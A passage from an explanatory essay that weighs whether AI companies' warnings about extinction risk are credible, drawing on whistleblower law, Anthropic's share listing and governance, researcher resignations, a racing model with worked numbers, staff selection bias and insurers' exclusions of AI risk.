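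The act makes retaliation cases easier for employees to win. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. But the act offers no reward like those under the False Claims Act, so a whistleblower may still lose a great deal of money.

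From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the protections of the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive also protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report or the danger is imminent. But it covers only breaches of the law, and a researcher may be worried about something that no law forbids.

### What the experts stand to gain

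Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day's trading, though its value later slipped towards $1 trillion. Many employees stood to become millionaires, if not billionaires, according to Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*

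Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The article also reports that a separate block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company, so each founder holds about 1.4%, worth roughly $14 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $2.8 billion. The pledge reduces their personal gain, but someone who plans to give shares to good causes still wants the share price to rise.

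Anthropic has tried to separate control of the company from financial interest in it. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that elects a majority of the board and is run by people with no financial stake in the company. The founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters and no right to profits. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust is not an independent check on the people it oversees.

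People who warn about AI for a living have stakes too. A non-profit that campaigns against extinction risk depends on donors who take the risk seriously, and its staff could lose income and standing if they concluded the risk was small. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. Adler co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, so he may benefit if people think the companies need outside standards.

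These stakes are usually much smaller than an early employee's shares, and some critics could earn more at an AI company. But money may not be the strongest influence on either side. Someone whose friends and reputation come from one camp may find it as hard to change their mind as someone with shares to sell.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. His reason was that researchers who could see the hazards kept working because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

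Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or calculated fear marketing before the share sale. But others had already given similar estimates. Geoffrey Hinton had put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given 10 to 25%. Axios adds that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

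Coxon gave up money by leaving Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested (Mills 2026, in *Scoop*), so he could not gain from a higher valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, and OpenAI might have benefited if he had damaged only Anthropic, but he accused both companies. His post drew more than 115 million views and made him famous.

His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere. It is weaker evidence about the size of the risk, because his warning was mainly a forecast of what the pressure to race would lead to. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

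### Whether a company's warnings count against its interest

A company that says its product might kill everyone is ordinarily speaking against its own interest, so the statement deserves extra weight. Anthropic's warnings do work against its interest by inviting regulation and protest. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. The founders also seem to have held their beliefs about risk before they made money from the company. Former employees told Nolan that the founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product.

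Anthropic has also kept to some of its principles even when doing so hurt the company. It refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated it a national security risk. The dispute was about misuse, not extinction, but it makes it harder to believe the company's stated principles are only for show.

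The warnings could be marketing, since a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one. The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that talk of existential risk required little sacrifice from Anthropic for five years and helped to set it apart as the careful company. That reputation can attract customers and researchers. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown, days after it had confidentially filed to go public. The suggestion was conditional on its global peers agreeing and on some means of enforcement, so it committed Anthropic to very little. Strict rules could also help an established company if start-ups cannot afford to comply.

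The share filing is weak evidence for either side. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and companies can face lawsuits over what they tell investors. But they can also face lawsuits over risks they leave out, so their lawyers list almost everything. Risks take up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger in the filing. If the company believed that talk of extinction would sell shares, it would have had reason to emphasize it more.

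Another explanation, from an economic model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, is that a company can want regulation for selfish reasons and still mean its warnings. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from the University of Chicago, describes the model, in which firms compete for a large prize and whatever they spend on speed they cannot spend on safety. A firm may join the race even if it expects the race to leave it worse off, because a catastrophe would harm it whether or not it took part.

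Some invented numbers show how. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a firm 100 and winning the race would bring it 20. If the firm stays out, its rivals create a 10% chance of catastrophe, for an expected result of −10. If it joins, the chance rises to 12%, but the firm has a one-in-three chance of winning if there is no catastrophe:

−(0.12 × 100) + 0.88 × (1/3) × 20 ≈ −6.1

The firm expects to lose by racing, but it would do worse by staying out. If common rules cut the chance of catastrophe to 4%, its expected result would rise to about +2.4. A firm in this position benefits from the rules because the danger is real, so its self-interest is no reason to think it is lying.

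The warnings are probably sincere, because people with very different stakes, including some who left and gave up money, describe the danger in similar terms. But they deserve less extra weight than a Boeing engineer's warning about the 737 MAX would have, because an AI company can also benefit from warning people.

### How sincere employees can add up to a biased company

Even if every employee is sincere, selection can bias an AI company's judgment, because the people who worry most about AI's risks tend not to join or stay. Financial incentives push in the same direction. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so a company that cared only about their money would treat the end of the world as no worse than bankruptcy. It might then accept some risk of catastrophe to stay in business.

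One reply is that AI companies have also selected for people who worry about AI. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, so they may have overestimated the danger, if anything. But worried employees can still be biased about who should build the technology. A company can attract people who think that the danger is grave and also that their own company should build the technology before someone less careful does. Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether to stay, and only Hubinger still takes part in Anthropic's decisions.

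Another reply is that large companies employ many people who have no strong views about where the technology is heading. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, so its staff are unlikely to share one bias. But employees without strong views are less likely to object to a risky decision.

The argument is hard to test, because a critic who finds no sign of biased hiring can always suggest a subtler filter, such as a preference for people who fit the company's culture. Researchers could make progress by asking people who receive job offers from AI companies to estimate the risk, then comparing the estimates of those who accept and those who decline. They could also compare the estimates of employees who leave and those who stay.

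### What insurers exclude and what that shows

Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so the price they set for covering AI would be useful evidence of how risky it is. Many are instead getting permission to exclude AI risk from their policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an April 2026 report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. By August, 2,369 records of exclusions for generative AI were in force, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026).

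Not all insurers exclude AI yet. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies do not mention it. CSIS thinks such policies generally cover AI losses, though the omission could lead to disputes over claims. Insurers priced many of these policies before AI was widely used, so they are covering the risk without having charged for it.

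A small specialist market sells explicit AI cover. The insurer CFC added it to seven product lines in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool after doing its own evaluation of the tool. Customers can buy at most $25–50 million of cover, far less than the largest AI companies need. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a single settlement. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) cites a report that both companies had considered using investors' money to settle lawsuits because insurers would not fully cover them.

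An insurer can refuse to cover a risk without thinking it is large. CSIS cites an assessment that generative AI fails three standard tests of insurability, because insurers do not know how large the losses could be, how often they will occur, or how their customers are using AI.

An insurer's inability to tell careful customers from careless ones can be enough to prevent a sale. Suppose half of an insurer's customers use AI carefully and have a 1% chance each year of a $1 million loss, while the careless half have a 5% chance. Claims would average $30,000 a year per customer. If the insurer charges everyone that amount, careful customers pay three times their expected loss, and many will drop the cover. The careless customers who remain will claim an average of $50,000 each, more than they pay. An insurer that foresees this may refuse to sell the cover, even though the average chance of a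 loss across all the original customers was only 3%.

Insurers also worry that a fault in one widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once, as a hurricane does. They have few past losses to learn from. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, few of which involve businesses that merely use AI. CSIS proposes collecting the missing data in a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the aviation hazard reporting system.

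The exclusions therefore show that insurers cannot confidently price ordinary AI losses such as lawsuits. They provide almost no evidence about the risk of extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim. Insurers also have little reason to study catastrophes that people would survive. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. An insurer that has sold $50 million of cover loses the same $50 million whether the incident costs $100 million or $100 billion, so it gains little by working out which is more likely.
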